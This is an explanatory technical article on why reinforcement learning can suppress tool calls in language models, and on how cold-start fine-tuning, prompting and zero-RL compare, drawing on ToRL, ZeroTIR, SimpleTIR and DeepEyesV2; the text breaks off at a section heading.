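# Cold-start fine-tuning versus zero-RL for keeping tool calls alive early in training

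## How reinforcement learning can remove tool calls before they pay off

Large language models can use outside tools such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or a function that enlarges part of an image. The model calls a tool by writing text in an agreed format, and a program runs the tool and returns the result as text. Developers commonly teach this skill in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce written demonstrations of tool use. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts questions on its own, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

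Reinforcement learning (RL) can undo the tool use a model learned from fine-tuning on demonstrations. A model that uses a tool badly gets more answers wrong with it than without it, so training that rewards correct answers makes it call the tool less. Calls can fall to almost nothing (tool-use collapse), even where competent use of the same tool would have raised the score later. Skipping the demonstrations doesn't prevent this, because a model without practice may call the tool rarely and badly from the first step. Researchers have tried three ways to start: demonstrations before RL, a prompt that asks for tool calls, and RL without demonstrations.

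### One attempt with a code tool

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a question, including any tool calls and their results. In *TORL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained models on competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. If the question were how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 7 but not by both, a rollout in their system would run as follows.

1. The prompt holds the question and one sentence asking the model to combine reasoning in words with programs.
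2. The model reasons briefly and writes a block of code, here a line that counts the numbers for which exactly one of the two divisibility tests holds.
3. When the model writes the marker that announces output, the system pauses generation, takes the latest code block and runs it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the training machinery.
4. The system inserts the printed result, 381, after the code, and the model carries on writing from there. If the code crashes, the system inserts the last line of the error message instead.
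5. The model states a final answer, and a checking program compares it with the reference answer.

Li and colleagues cap the number of tool calls executed in each rollout, by default at one, because each call pauses generation and leaves expensive hardware idle. In *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), a very similar method called ZeroTIR stops generation when the model opens a code block and again when it closes the block.

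The number 381 is now in the middle of the training text, although the interpreter produced it. Li and colleagues therefore mask the tool's output, which means leaving it out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Without the mask, an update would also train the model to predict what the interpreter prints. They report that masking made training markedly more stable. The call itself stays unmasked because the model wrote it, so training reinforces or discourages the call depending on the final answer.

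In their default runs, that credit depends only on the final answer, which earns 1 if correct and −1 if incorrect. This is an *outcome-only reward*, so it doesn't depend on whether the model called a tool or whether the call made sense. Suppose the model had written a test for "divisible by 3 or 7" and forgotten to exclude numbers divisible by both. The interpreter would have returned 428, the model would have copied it into the answer, and the whole rollout would have earned −1 because of one wrong operator. Some later experiments add a *tool bonus*, which is extra reward for calling a tool, often given only when the answer is also right.

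The key metric here is the *tool-initiation rate*, the share of rollouts that contain at least one tool call. Papers count it in slightly different ways. Li and colleagues report the share of responses that contain code, whereas others count only rollouts in which the system tried to execute a call, which leaves out malformed ones. Small differences between papers therefore mean little, and it is more informative to see whether the rate rises or falls within one experiment.

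### From grades to updates

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate how promising a partial answer is. GRPO does without that network and compares attempts at the same question with each other, which saves memory. For each question the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The *advantage* of rollout $i$, in the form given by DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is

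$$\mathrm{Adv}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes tokens (the word fragments a model writes) more likely in rollouts with a positive advantage and less likely in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift a probability, and some versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 makes no difference, because the normalisation cancels the change.

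Suppose seven of the eight rollouts in a group reason without code and three of them are right, while the eighth calls the interpreter and gets the wrong answer. The three correct rollouts each receive an advantage of about +1.29, and the five wrong ones about −0.77. Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, it penalizes the decision to open a code block as much as the error in the code, even though the decision may have been sound. If instead all seven tool-free rollouts fail and the one with code succeeds, the call receives about +2.65. A single success like this can do a lot to keep tool use alive, but the model has to sample one first.

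If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes this as a failure mode of GRPO, because the group produces no gradient and the model learns nothing from it. Hard questions produce most such groups, and they are also where a calculator or a search engine should help most.

### Three starts and two unreliable labels

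A *base model* is a model that has been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Some of the experiments start from base models, and others from models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions or to reason at length. A *cold start* means supervised fine-tuning on tool-use demonstrations before RL. A prompted start puts instructions or worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. *Zero-RL* means RL with no tool-use demonstrations first. The line between prompting and zero-RL is not sharp. Li and colleagues give their base models no demonstrations, but the single sentence in their prompt asks for programs.

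Papers use both labels in conflicting ways. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a base model trained by RL with no prior fine-tuning, and "cold-start data" refers to the thousands of demonstrations that DeepSeek-R1 was trained on before RL. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term in the opposite sense, describing R1-Zero's method as a "cold-start approach" because it skipped fine-tuning. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) does the same with "GRPO Cold Start", which applies RL directly to an instruction-tuned model, and also describes those runs as trained "from scratch".

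The term "zero" has a similar weakness. As DeepSeek uses it, it implies both that RL starts from a base model and that no fine-tuning stage comes before RL, but a run can meet the second condition without the first. Qian and colleagues didn't train their models on demonstrations immediately before RL, but the models were already instruction-tuned and may have known how a tool call should look. A zero-RL result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model the run started from.

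### An equation for the tool-initiation rate

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, wrote down a small mathematical model of how outcome-only training changes tool use. Fix one question. Let $I$ be the tool-initiation rate on it, $C$ the accuracy of the rollouts that use a tool, and $D$ the accuracy of those that do not. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = IC + (1-I)D$$

The derivation starts from one small update of length $h$. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of a complete rollout $\tau$, and let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The update moves to the distribution with the highest expected reward, less a penalty for moving away from $p$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, divided by $h$. The best choice multiplies each rollout's probability by $e^{hR(\tau)}$ and rescales so that the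 total is still one. Letting $h$ shrink to zero gives

$$\frac{dp(\tau)}{dt} = \big(R(\tau) - A\big)\,p(\tau)$$

Correct rollouts grow at a rate proportional to $1-A$, and wrong ones shrink at a rate proportional to $A$. Now add this up over all rollouts that use a tool. Their probabilities sum to $I$, and the correct ones among them sum to $IC$, so

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = IC - AI = I(C - A)$$

Substituting the expression for $A$ gives $C - A = (1-I)(C-D)$, and therefore

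$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Reinforcement learning increases tool use when rollouts with tools are correct more often than rollouts without them, and reduces it when they are correct less often. Only this relative accuracy matters, so if a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time with a tool and 70% of the time without it, training reduces tool use on that question.

In the same calculation, accuracy within each kind of rollout keeps rising, with $dC/dt = C(1-C)$ and the same equation for $D$. A model can therefore get better at using a tool while using it less and less.

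Hu and colleagues call the analysis idealised and state that it does not reproduce GRPO exactly. It covers one question at a time and assumes a finite set of possible rollouts, each with a positive initial probability. The set-up implies two further simplifications. Each rollout's probability can change freely, with no shared network parameters through which training on one question could alter behaviour on another. The update also uses exact probabilities instead of the handful of samples available in real training, so there is no sampling noise.

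Some evidence supports the view that RL shifts probability among answers the model could already produce. *DeepSeekMath* reports that RL improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but not the chance that at least one sample was right. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) tracked how many of 16 sampled responses to each question were right during training with tools, and found that RL mainly pushed questions towards having all 16 right. Questions with no correct response stayed hard, but their share did fall, which would not obviously happen if RL only shifted probability among the same 16 samples.

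### Where the rate ends up

The consequence that matters most for choosing a start takes only a few more lines. Hu and colleagues do not work it out, so the arithmetic here is an addition to their paper. In the idealised model, training multiplies every correct rollout by the same growing factor. Wrong rollouts die out, and the correct ones keep the proportions they had at the beginning. The final tool rate is therefore the share of *initially correct* rollouts that used the tool:

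$$I_{\text{final}} = \frac{I_0 C_0}{I_0 C_0 + (1-I_0) D_0}$$

Four invented starts on the same question, with tool-free accuracy fixed at 40%, show what the formula implies.

| Start | Tool-initiation rate at first | Accuracy with tool | Accuracy without | Final tool-initiation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, poor calls | 5% | 10% | 40% | 1.3% |
| Rare, fairly good calls | 5% | 35% | 40% | 4.4% |
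| Frequent, poor calls | 60% | 10% | 40% | 27% |
| Frequent, fairly good calls | 60% | 35% | 40% | 57% |

In all four rows the tool is worse than no tool, so all four call rates fall, but to different levels. A start can protect tool calls by making them more frequent, more successful, or both. The two effects multiply, because the final odds of a call equal the initial odds times $C_0/D_0$. Demonstrations can change both the initial odds and $C_0/D_0$. A prompt that asks for tools raises the initial odds, but it raises $C_0/D_0$ only if it also helps the model make better calls.

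In the first row, tool calls decline before they pay off. By the time accuracy with the tool has risen from 10% to 40%, the level where tool-free accuracy started, tool-free accuracy has reached 80% and the tool-initiation rate has roughly halved, to 2.6%. Tool-free answers started out more accurate and stayed ahead as both improved, so training kept reducing the share of rollouts that used the tool.

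Tool calls that start out rare can also stay rare even when they succeed more often. If tool-using rollouts are correct 80% of the time and tool-free ones 40%, but only 5% of rollouts use tools at the start, the final share that use tools is 9.5%. Once nearly every rollout is correct, an outcome-only reward no longer favors either kind.

In a zero-RL run, the starting values of $C$ and $D$ come from pretraining and can vary considerably with the pretraining data. *DeepSeekMath* trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on different data mixtures and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a few worked examples in the prompt. After training on mathematical text alone, the model solved 20.5% of the problems in words and 11.4% by writing Python. When the mixture included code, it solved 17.6% in words and 19.7% with Python. The prompts dictated which method the model used,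 so these results only approximate $C$ and $D$. Still, the method that scored higher depended on the pretraining data, so identical zero-RL could move two base models in opposite directions.

In real runs, the tool-use rate can also fall further than the formula allows. In the idealised model, it can never drop below the share of starting rollouts that both used a tool and got the right answer. Hu and colleagues' most severe collapse, from about 60% to 0.12%, would require that fewer than one starting rollout in 800 met both conditions, which is hard to believe of a model just trained on tool-use demonstrations. Shared parameters are the most likely reason for the larger fall. Training that makes the model less likely to open a tool call on easy questions will also make it less likely to open one on hard questions, including those where the tool had been helping.

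### Rare calls in small groups

The equation also assumes that training uses every possible rollout, but GRPO samples only a few per question. If the model calls a tool in 1% of rollouts, a group of eight contains at least one call only 7.7% of the time, since $1 - 0.99^8 = 0.077$. At a 40% call rate, this rises to 98%. Qian and colleagues sample four rollouts per question, Hu and colleagues five, and Li and colleagues sixteen, so at a 1% call rate their groups would contain at least one call 3.9%, 4.9% and 14.9% of the time, respectively.

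When no rollout in a group calls a tool, the model learns nothing from that group about calling tools. The group's advantages sum to zero, so the correct rollouts reinforce answering without a tool about as much as the incorrect ones discourage it. Training on the group improves the model's reasoning without tools but leaves its tool use unchanged.

Reinforcement learning increases tool use only through calls that end in a right answer. With call rate $q$, accuracy $p$ among tool-using rollouts and a group of $N$ rollouts, the chance of at least one correct tool-using rollout is $1-(1-qp)^N$. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Diao and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression to analyse the same problem. For groups of eight, it gives these values:

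| Call rate | Accuracy with tool | Group contains a call | Group contains a correct tool-using rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 3.9% |
| 40% | 35% | 98% | 70% |
| 60% | 35% | 99.9% | 85% |

The chance of a useful example rises about twentyfold from the second row to the last. Call frequency and success rate multiply, as in the equation, so a start that improves both multiplies the two gains.

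The size of a training batch weakens the argument somewhat. Li and colleagues draw 16 rollouts for each of 128 questions at every step, 2,048 in all. At a 1% call rate and 10% accuracy, a step would still contain about 20 calls, two of them in correct rollouts. Because all questions share one network, those two calls can influence behaviour on every question, but so can the 18 in incorrect rollouts. Filtering can also remove the two successes. *Agent RL Scaling Law* keeps training stable by discarding groups in which fewer than 20% of the answers are right. With 16 samples per question, this excludes a correct rollout that used the tool from the update if the other 15 failed.

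Kang and colleagues measured this while training vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with a Python interpreter, web search and an image zoom. The models had already been fine-tuned on correct demonstrations, about a quarter of which contained a tool call. During GRPO with groups of eight, the tool-initiation rate began near 27% and stayed between 20% and 35%. On about 40% of the questions where the model tried a tool, every rollout that used one was wrong. On about 25% of the questions where it produced tool-free rollouts, all of those rollouts were wrong.

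Part of that gap arises because few rollouts use tools, which makes it weaker evidence that the calls were bad. At a 27% call rate, an average group of eight has about two rollouts that use tools and six that don't, and two attempts are much more likely than six to all fail. If every rollout had an independent 50% chance of being right, both tool-using rollouts would fail 25% of the time, and all six tool-free ones would fail 1.6% of the time. The cause matters little for learning, since the calls on those questions receive no positive advantage either way. Tool use did not collapse in this experiment but only failed to grow, a milder problem that is consistent with a start that had made calls reasonably common.

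Their remedy applies when every tool-using rollout in a group fails. They keep the reasoning before the call and resample the call and everything after it, so every new attempt uses a tool and $q$ is one. Using 25% more sampling for these attempts beat doubling the number of ordinary rollouts by 1.1 percentage points. This supports the sampling account, because extra rollouts help tool use only in proportion to how many of them contain a call.

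### When a rate falls and then recovers

The equation implies that the tool-initiation rate for any single question can only rise throughout or fall throughout. The odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor $e^t$ in tool-using and tool-free rollouts, so whichever kind was more accurate at the start remains so, and the sign of $C - D$ never changes. Over whole runs, however, code use in ZeroTIR dipped early and then climbed, and the rate in one of Hu and colleagues' runs dropped from 58.5% to 2.9% before rising to 19.1%.

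The obvious candidate is skill that carries over between questions. A model that learns to write valid Python on one problem writes better Python on the next, so $C$ can rise above $D$ on questions where the tool used to hurt. The equation omits this effect because it has no shared parameters.

A simpler explanation is also possible, because published curves pool many questions. For example, a model might answer an easy question with 30% accuracy using the tool and 60% without it, and a hard question with 2% accuracy using the tool and 0.1% without it. If it starts by calling the tool 40% of the time on each, calls on the easy question fall quickly, because correct answers are common and most come without the tool. Calls on the hard question rise slowly, because correct answers are rare at first. Under the idealised equation, the average call rate falls from 40% to about 36% and then rises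 to 59%, even though learning on one question has no effect on the other. Tracking call rates and accuracies for each question could distinguish the two explanations, but a pooled curve cannot.

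## Mathematics with a code interpreter: ToRL and ZeroTIR

Two studies from the spring of 2025, ToRL and ZeroTIR, are the strongest evidence that a model can learn to call a tool through reinforcement learning alone. Both gave models from Alibaba's Qwen family a Python interpreter and rewarded correct answers to competition math problems, with no demonstrations of tool use beforehand. Code use grew in both studies, largely because several of the starting models already wrote Python in their answers before any RL.

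### ToRL: one sentence of instruction and one call

Li and colleagues started from the base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a branch of Qwen specialised in mathematics, at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They collected 75,149 questions with checkable answers and kept 28,740 of balanced difficulty. They prompted the model to "integrate natural language reasoning with programs" and to put its final answer in a box. In the default runs, only this prompt encouraged the model to use code, since the reward depended only on correctness.

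The share of responses containing code doubled from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps. A growing share of the code ran without errors, and more of it came before the final answer instead of after it as a check. Checks could still catch mistakes, as in a late example about twelve numbered balls. The model first reasoned in words to the set 2, 10 and 13, although no ball was numbered 13. It then wrote a program, which returned 3, 10 and 12, and corrected its answer.

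On AIME24, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, ToRL's 7B model scored 43.3%, or 13 of 30 questions. RL without an interpreter scored about 14 points lower, or roughly four questions. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the 7B model, trained with supervised fine-tuning and then RL, scored 26.7% with the interpreter and the same limit of one call. Across five benchmarks, ToRL's 7B model averaged 56.1% and Alibaba's 47.4%. Zero-RL therefore beat a model that had been fine-tuned first, but the two recipes differ in much more than the use of demonstrations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

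Li and colleagues also varied two settings on the 1.5B model. Allowing two calls per response instead of one raised average accuracy by about two points and lengthened a training step from 237 to 288 seconds. A step without any tool took 118 seconds. They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward of any response whose code failed to run, but this didn't improve accuracy. They suspect that the penalty pushed the model towards trivially simple programs. Such a penalty also makes calling a tool riskier for a model whose code often crashes, so it could discourage tool calls early in training.

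The paper describes these capabilities as emerging without explicit instruction. That description fits self-correction and cross-checking, but the prompt does ask for programs, so the 40% starting rate could come from the prompt, the model's existing tendencies or both.

### What Qwen models write before any RL

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured those habits by giving several models the 500 competition problems of MATH-500, with no interpreter and no request for code, and counting the answers that contained Python. In a separate test, they forced each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

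| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall accuracy | Overall, forced to start with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | – | 3.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
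| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, the paper gives 28.0% in its text and 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy.)

Both of ToRL's starting models wrote code in more than half of their answers and were two to three times as accurate when they did. Under the previous section's tool-initiation equation, this is close to the best possible start, because calls are common and attempts with calls succeed more often. The comparison is imperfect because each model chose when to write code and may have chosen questions that suited it. The forced opening avoids this problem, and it also raised the accuracy of both mathematics models, by 15 and 24 points.

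The models achieved this without running any code. When asked for the distance between two points, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short program, then a section labelled "output" containing 10.816653826391969, and finally the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. The model had generated the output itself, and it was correct to 14 decimal places. ToRL's system inserts the interpreter's real result at the point where the model would have generated its own, so the model didn't have to learn a new call syntax.

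Shao and colleagues conjecture that Qwen2.5-Math saw many worked solutions with code during pretraining. The model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but it stopped writing code when they rewrote the same problems as different stories. Its use of code therefore seems to depend more on whether a question looks like a benchmark question than on whether computing would help.

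It is less clear why ToRL started at 40% when the same model family wrote code in 54% to 65% of answers here. ToRL used different questions and a different prompt, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts. Even irrelevant placeholder text sometimes raised its initial accuracy a great deal. The sentence asking for programs can't be the main reason the models wrote code, since they did so at least as often without it.

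In the last column of the table, the same instruction that helped the mathematics models nearly halved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and more than halved that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. No interpreter ran the code, so these drops overstate the harm the instruction would do in a real tool setting. Still, a prompted start can increase the number of calls from a model whose calls are bad, and outcome-only training will then discourage those calls.

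### The same habit without an interpreter

Qwen2.5-7B matters most here because ZeroTIR and the later SimpleTIR both start from it. It wrote code in nine answers out of ten and did worse with code than without. According to the equation, RL that rewards correct answers should reduce code use, and without an interpreter it does. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the model for 300 steps with no code execution. Code use on MATH-500 fell from 89.1% to 12.4%, while accuracy rose from 40.8% to 71.0%. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, 93.9% of this model's accuracy gain came from questions on which it switched from code to words.

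The equation correctly predicts the direction of the change but badly underestimates its size. If all of MATH-500 were a single question, the formula for the final rate would give Qwen2.5-7B a drop from 92% to only 88%. Training that discourages code on one question evidently discourages it on others, and accuracy when reasoning in words can improve substantially in ways that the idealised model leaves out.

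Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code less often after training without an interpreter. Under a correctness reward, its code use first rose sharply, then declined as its reasoning in words improved. After 150 steps, 237 of 500 answers (47%) contained code, down from 65%. ToRL trained the same model with an interpreter, and code use kept rising through the first 100 steps. The two experiments differ in prompts and questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the interpreter is a likely reason for the difference. Without one, the model has to make up its program's output, so writing code helps little once it can reason about as well in words.

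*Agent RL Scaling Law* makes a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-7B with PPO twice on the same questions, once with no calls allowed and once with up to 20, and testing both models with an interpreter. The model trained with calls scored 3.490 on the paper's code measure and averaged 31.0% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.143 and 22.7% for the model trained without them. That model was limited to four calls per question at test time, but it made very few.

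### ZeroTIR: general base models, and a dip before the rise

ZeroTIR, the method in that paper, used general Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters instead of the mathematics branch, partly because starting with existing tool skills could hide how tool use develops. The models were trained with either PPO or Reinforce++, which, like GRPO, doesn't use PPO's second network. At 7B the two algorithms reached similar accuracy, but Reinforce++ was close to its best after about 400 steps, while PPO needed more than 700. Tool use grew under both, so the growth isn't specific to GRPO.

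ZeroTIR's filter discards groups in which fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the answers are right. The upper limit may have helped to preserve tool calls, because it removes easy questions, which a model can usually answer without code. This has not been tested in a run without the filter.

Code use in ZeroTIR fell before it rose. The early fall is unsurprising, because Qwen2.5-7B initially does much worse with an interpreter than without one. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, tested the untrained model on MATH-500, where it scored 51.9% in plain text and 18.0% when it could call an interpreter over several turns. *Agent RL Scaling Law* attributes the later rise to the model overcoming its early trouble with writing code, after which the share of correct answers that use code increases along with the reward. That explanation is plausible, but pooled curves aren't enough to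 confirm it.

Over 90% of the correct answers that used code ran it only once, even where the limit allowed more. The paper attributes this to early attempts at several calls earning little reward because the code is poor, so the model learns to make one good call. ToRL's default limit of one call therefore probably hurt performance less than it might seem. A higher limit still helped on average, and models trained with up to eight calls gained most when they could also make many calls at test time.

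The tool added much less at 32B than at 7B. At 7B, the model with the tool averaged 31.0%, compared with 18.9% for a tool-free model trained with PPO on the same questions. At 32B, the tool-free model averaged 35.9%, and four ZeroTIR evaluations ranged from 34.2% to 39.3%. The 32B comparison is loose because the question sets and algorithms differ, but a model that already reasons well in words may gain less from code.

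### A small model that hardly used the tool

ZeroTIR's 1.5B runs come closest to the failure that cold starts are supposed to prevent. The rows of this table differ only in the call limit, and each limit applied in both training and testing.

| Call limit | Code measure | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 0.073 | 10.3% |
| 4 | 2.161 | 16.3% |
| 20 | 4.090 | 17.2% |

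It is unclear exactly what the "code ratio" in the middle column measures. Some values are above one, so it isn't a share of responses, and a 7B run with a limit of two calls scored 3.686, so it isn't the average number of executed calls. Still, 0.073 is close to zero, and the model with that ratio, which had a limit of two, was no more accurate than the one with no tool. With a limit of four, it used code and gained six points.

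The starting model may be part of the explanation. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote no code, so RL had no tendency to write code to reinforce, although the model could use Python with some success when forced to. ToRL's 1.5B model was the same size and had an even tighter limit of one call, but it often wrote code from the start. On AIME24 it beat RL without the tool by as much as 12 points.

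It is harder to explain why two more calls would matter so much. A larger limit gives a model that codes poorly more chances to fix a crash. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of running properly, at least one of two attempts would succeed 51% of the time and at least one of four 76% of the time. That would make solutions that use the tool more accurate early on, when training either reinforces tool use or suppresses it. But the table shows only one run per limit, and a different random seed might have changed the outcome. On several benchmarks, a single question is worth more than three points. The final numbers also don't show whether code use collapsed at a limit of two or never became common. Zero-RL without a coding habit worked in some settings and failed in a similar one, which is a weaker result than ToRL's steady rise suggests.

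### SimpleTIR: when several calls break training

Frequent calls at the start don't guarantee a stable run. Xue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and 32B base models to use the interpreter over several turns, writing code, reading the result and continuing. Training was smooth when the model gave a single response with one optional code block. Multi-turn training had sudden jumps in update size, and accuracy collapsed.

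They trace the problem to the text that the interpreter returns, which can look unlike anything the model would write and becomes part of the input for the next turn. The model then continues more erratically and more often samples tokens to which it gave very low probability. Those tokens also enter the input, which makes the following turn worse. In one example, the first turn looks normal, unlikely passages appear in the second and third, and the fourth is nonsense. Masking the interpreter's output in the loss, as ToRL does, doesn't help here, because the model itself generated the unlikely tokens.

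Unlikely tokens produce large updates. For a sampled token $c$, the size of the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is proportional to

$$\rho\,|\mathrm{Adv}|\,\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

Here $P$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and $\rho$ is the sampled token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when it was sampled. Suppose one token has a probability of 95% and the rest is spread thinly over many others. The square root is about 0.05 if the model samples the likely token and about 1.38, some 28 times as large, if it samples a token with a probability of 0.1%.

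The factor $\rho$ can increase the gradient much more. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.001% to 0.1%, $\rho$ is 100. The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO caps the effect of a high $\rho$ when the advantage is positive but not when it is negative, so failed attempts with many unlikely tokens can produce very large gradients.

All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a failure in the fourth turn also penalises sound reasoning and code in the first. Xue and colleagues argue that this pushes the model back towards single-turn answers. This mechanism differs from the one in the tool-initiation equation, which concerns the average accuracy of tool use, but it also discourages longer tool use before the model has learned to do it well.

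The remedy is a filter for *void turns*, which contain neither a complete code block nor a final answer. Examples include half-written code, repetitive text and responses that stop too early. If any turn in a rollout is void, the method excludes the whole rollout from the update. It therefore doesn't penalize attempts that broke down midway, many of which would otherwise have trained the model away from using the tool over several turns.

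With the filter, the 7B model reached 50.5% on AIME24 and 88.4% on MATH-500. Plain multi-turn training peaked at 20.8% and 73.1% within 1,000 steps, and its AIME24 score was slightly below the 22.1% from text-only RL. On AIME24, filtering by low token probability instead gave 23.3%, and filtering by high $\rho$ gave 26.3%. Stopping generation at a void turn but still training on the rollout gave 26.1%, so most of the gain comes from leaving these rollouts out of the update.

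Xue and colleagues also made smaller choices that kept the format close to what a base model knows. They avoided chat templates, the markers that separate speakers in a conversation, and introduced each result with a plain phrase. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports avoiding the templates. It found that the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. A poorly chosen format can make a base model score below its ability, and zero-RL then has to start from that lower score.

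At 32B, SimpleTIR scored 59.9% on AIME24, while ReTool, which fine-tunes on demonstrations before RL, scored 67.0%. On AIME25 they were level, at 49.2% and 49.3%. Xue and colleagues say the cold start significantly boosts accuracy but claim that zero-RL produces more variety. They had another language model classify the correct responses. Step-by-step refinement over several programs appeared in 46.5% of SimpleTIR's and 18.9% of ReTool's, and error correction in 38.0% and 25.8%. ReTool also started from an instruction-tuned mathematics model, so neither the accuracy gap nor the difference in style can be attributed to the demonstrations alone.

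### Results from a single model family

A rising rate of code use doesn't prove that training rewarded code for being useful. Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, again without an interpreter. Code use rose from 65% to as much as 95.6% of answers, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They attribute this to GRPO's clipping rule, which can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. When they removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. In their February 2026 revision, they keep this explanation and stress that such effects depend heavily on the model.

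Others disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) discusses the clipping explanation alongside two alternatives and leaves the question open. One alternative is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The other is that a strong model may improve under almost any reward, with clipping having too little effect to matter. Wu and colleagues lean towards this explanation because random rewards also helped on some logic tasks that showed no sign of contamination.

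Some of ToRL's climb from 40% to 80% could therefore come from reinforcing a habit the model already had, regardless of what the interpreter contributed. ToRL's accuracy is better evidence that the tool helped. The comparison run without an interpreter used the same family of models, so contamination should have raised its score too. On AIME25, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, ToRL's 7B model solved nine of 30 questions, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version with the interpreter solved five. This also suggests that the tool helped, though a difference of four questions is small.

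Every successful run described here started from a Qwen model. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), a later comparison of RL with and without code execution, also used one, Qwen3-8B. Measurements on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct suggest that the result may not carry over easily to other families. That model wrote no code on MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues found that it wrote none on two sets of logic tasks before RL either. After RL with four different rewards, its code use on the logic tasks never exceeded 0.8%.

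None of these Llama tests included an interpreter or a request for programs. Llama models can write Python, and ToRL's one-sentence instruction might be enough to get them to do it. The prompt would then have to supply much of the tendency to write code that Qwen2.5-Math got from pretraining. If the resulting code were poor, the equation predicts that RL would remove it again.

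## Image tools: pilot runs that stopped calling tools, and exceptions

Vision-language models can call tools that crop, enlarge, rotate or measure a picture. Three research teams first tried to teach this by zero-RL, saw tool calls fade, and added a cold start. Other teams kept image tools in use without demonstrations, mostly with a tool that crops and enlarges. Calling such a tool is easier than writing image-processing code. All the models again come from the Qwen family, but these are instruction-tuned, so "zero-RL" here never means starting from a base model.

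### The DeepEyesV2 pilot

In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write Python to process images and also search the web. They first ran a pilot that applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-VL, following the recipe of DeepEyes, an earlier system that had learned to crop images by RL alone. The pilot failed, and unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely reason, since four of them had also worked on DeepEyes.

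1. Early in training the model occasionally tried to write Python, but the code was often buggy or failed to run.
2. As training continued, the model gradually stopped writing code.
3. It settled on a short chain of reasoning followed by a direct answer.

Hong and colleagues show the decline by plotting the number of tool calls and the average response length over training.

Their later tests suggest why it happened. The untrained 7B model did worse in the tool setting than it did without tools. The table shows both scores, and the finished system's scores after its cold start and after RL.

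| Benchmark | Original, no tools | Original, with tools | After cold start | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (details in large images) | 78.5% | 63.9% | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| CharXiv, reasoning (charts) | 40.2% | 35.7% | 44.3% | 48.9% |
| MathVista (maths with pictures) | 68.3% | 65.3% | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| MathVerse (maths with diagrams) | 45.6% | 36.2% | 47.1% | 52.7% |

At the start of training, tools lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, by as much as 14.6 points. According to the tool-initiation equation, outcome-only training should then reduce tool use, and it did. This accuracy comparison is approximate because the tool setting also adds a long system prompt, which could itself distract the model.

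### What a conditional tool bonus pays for

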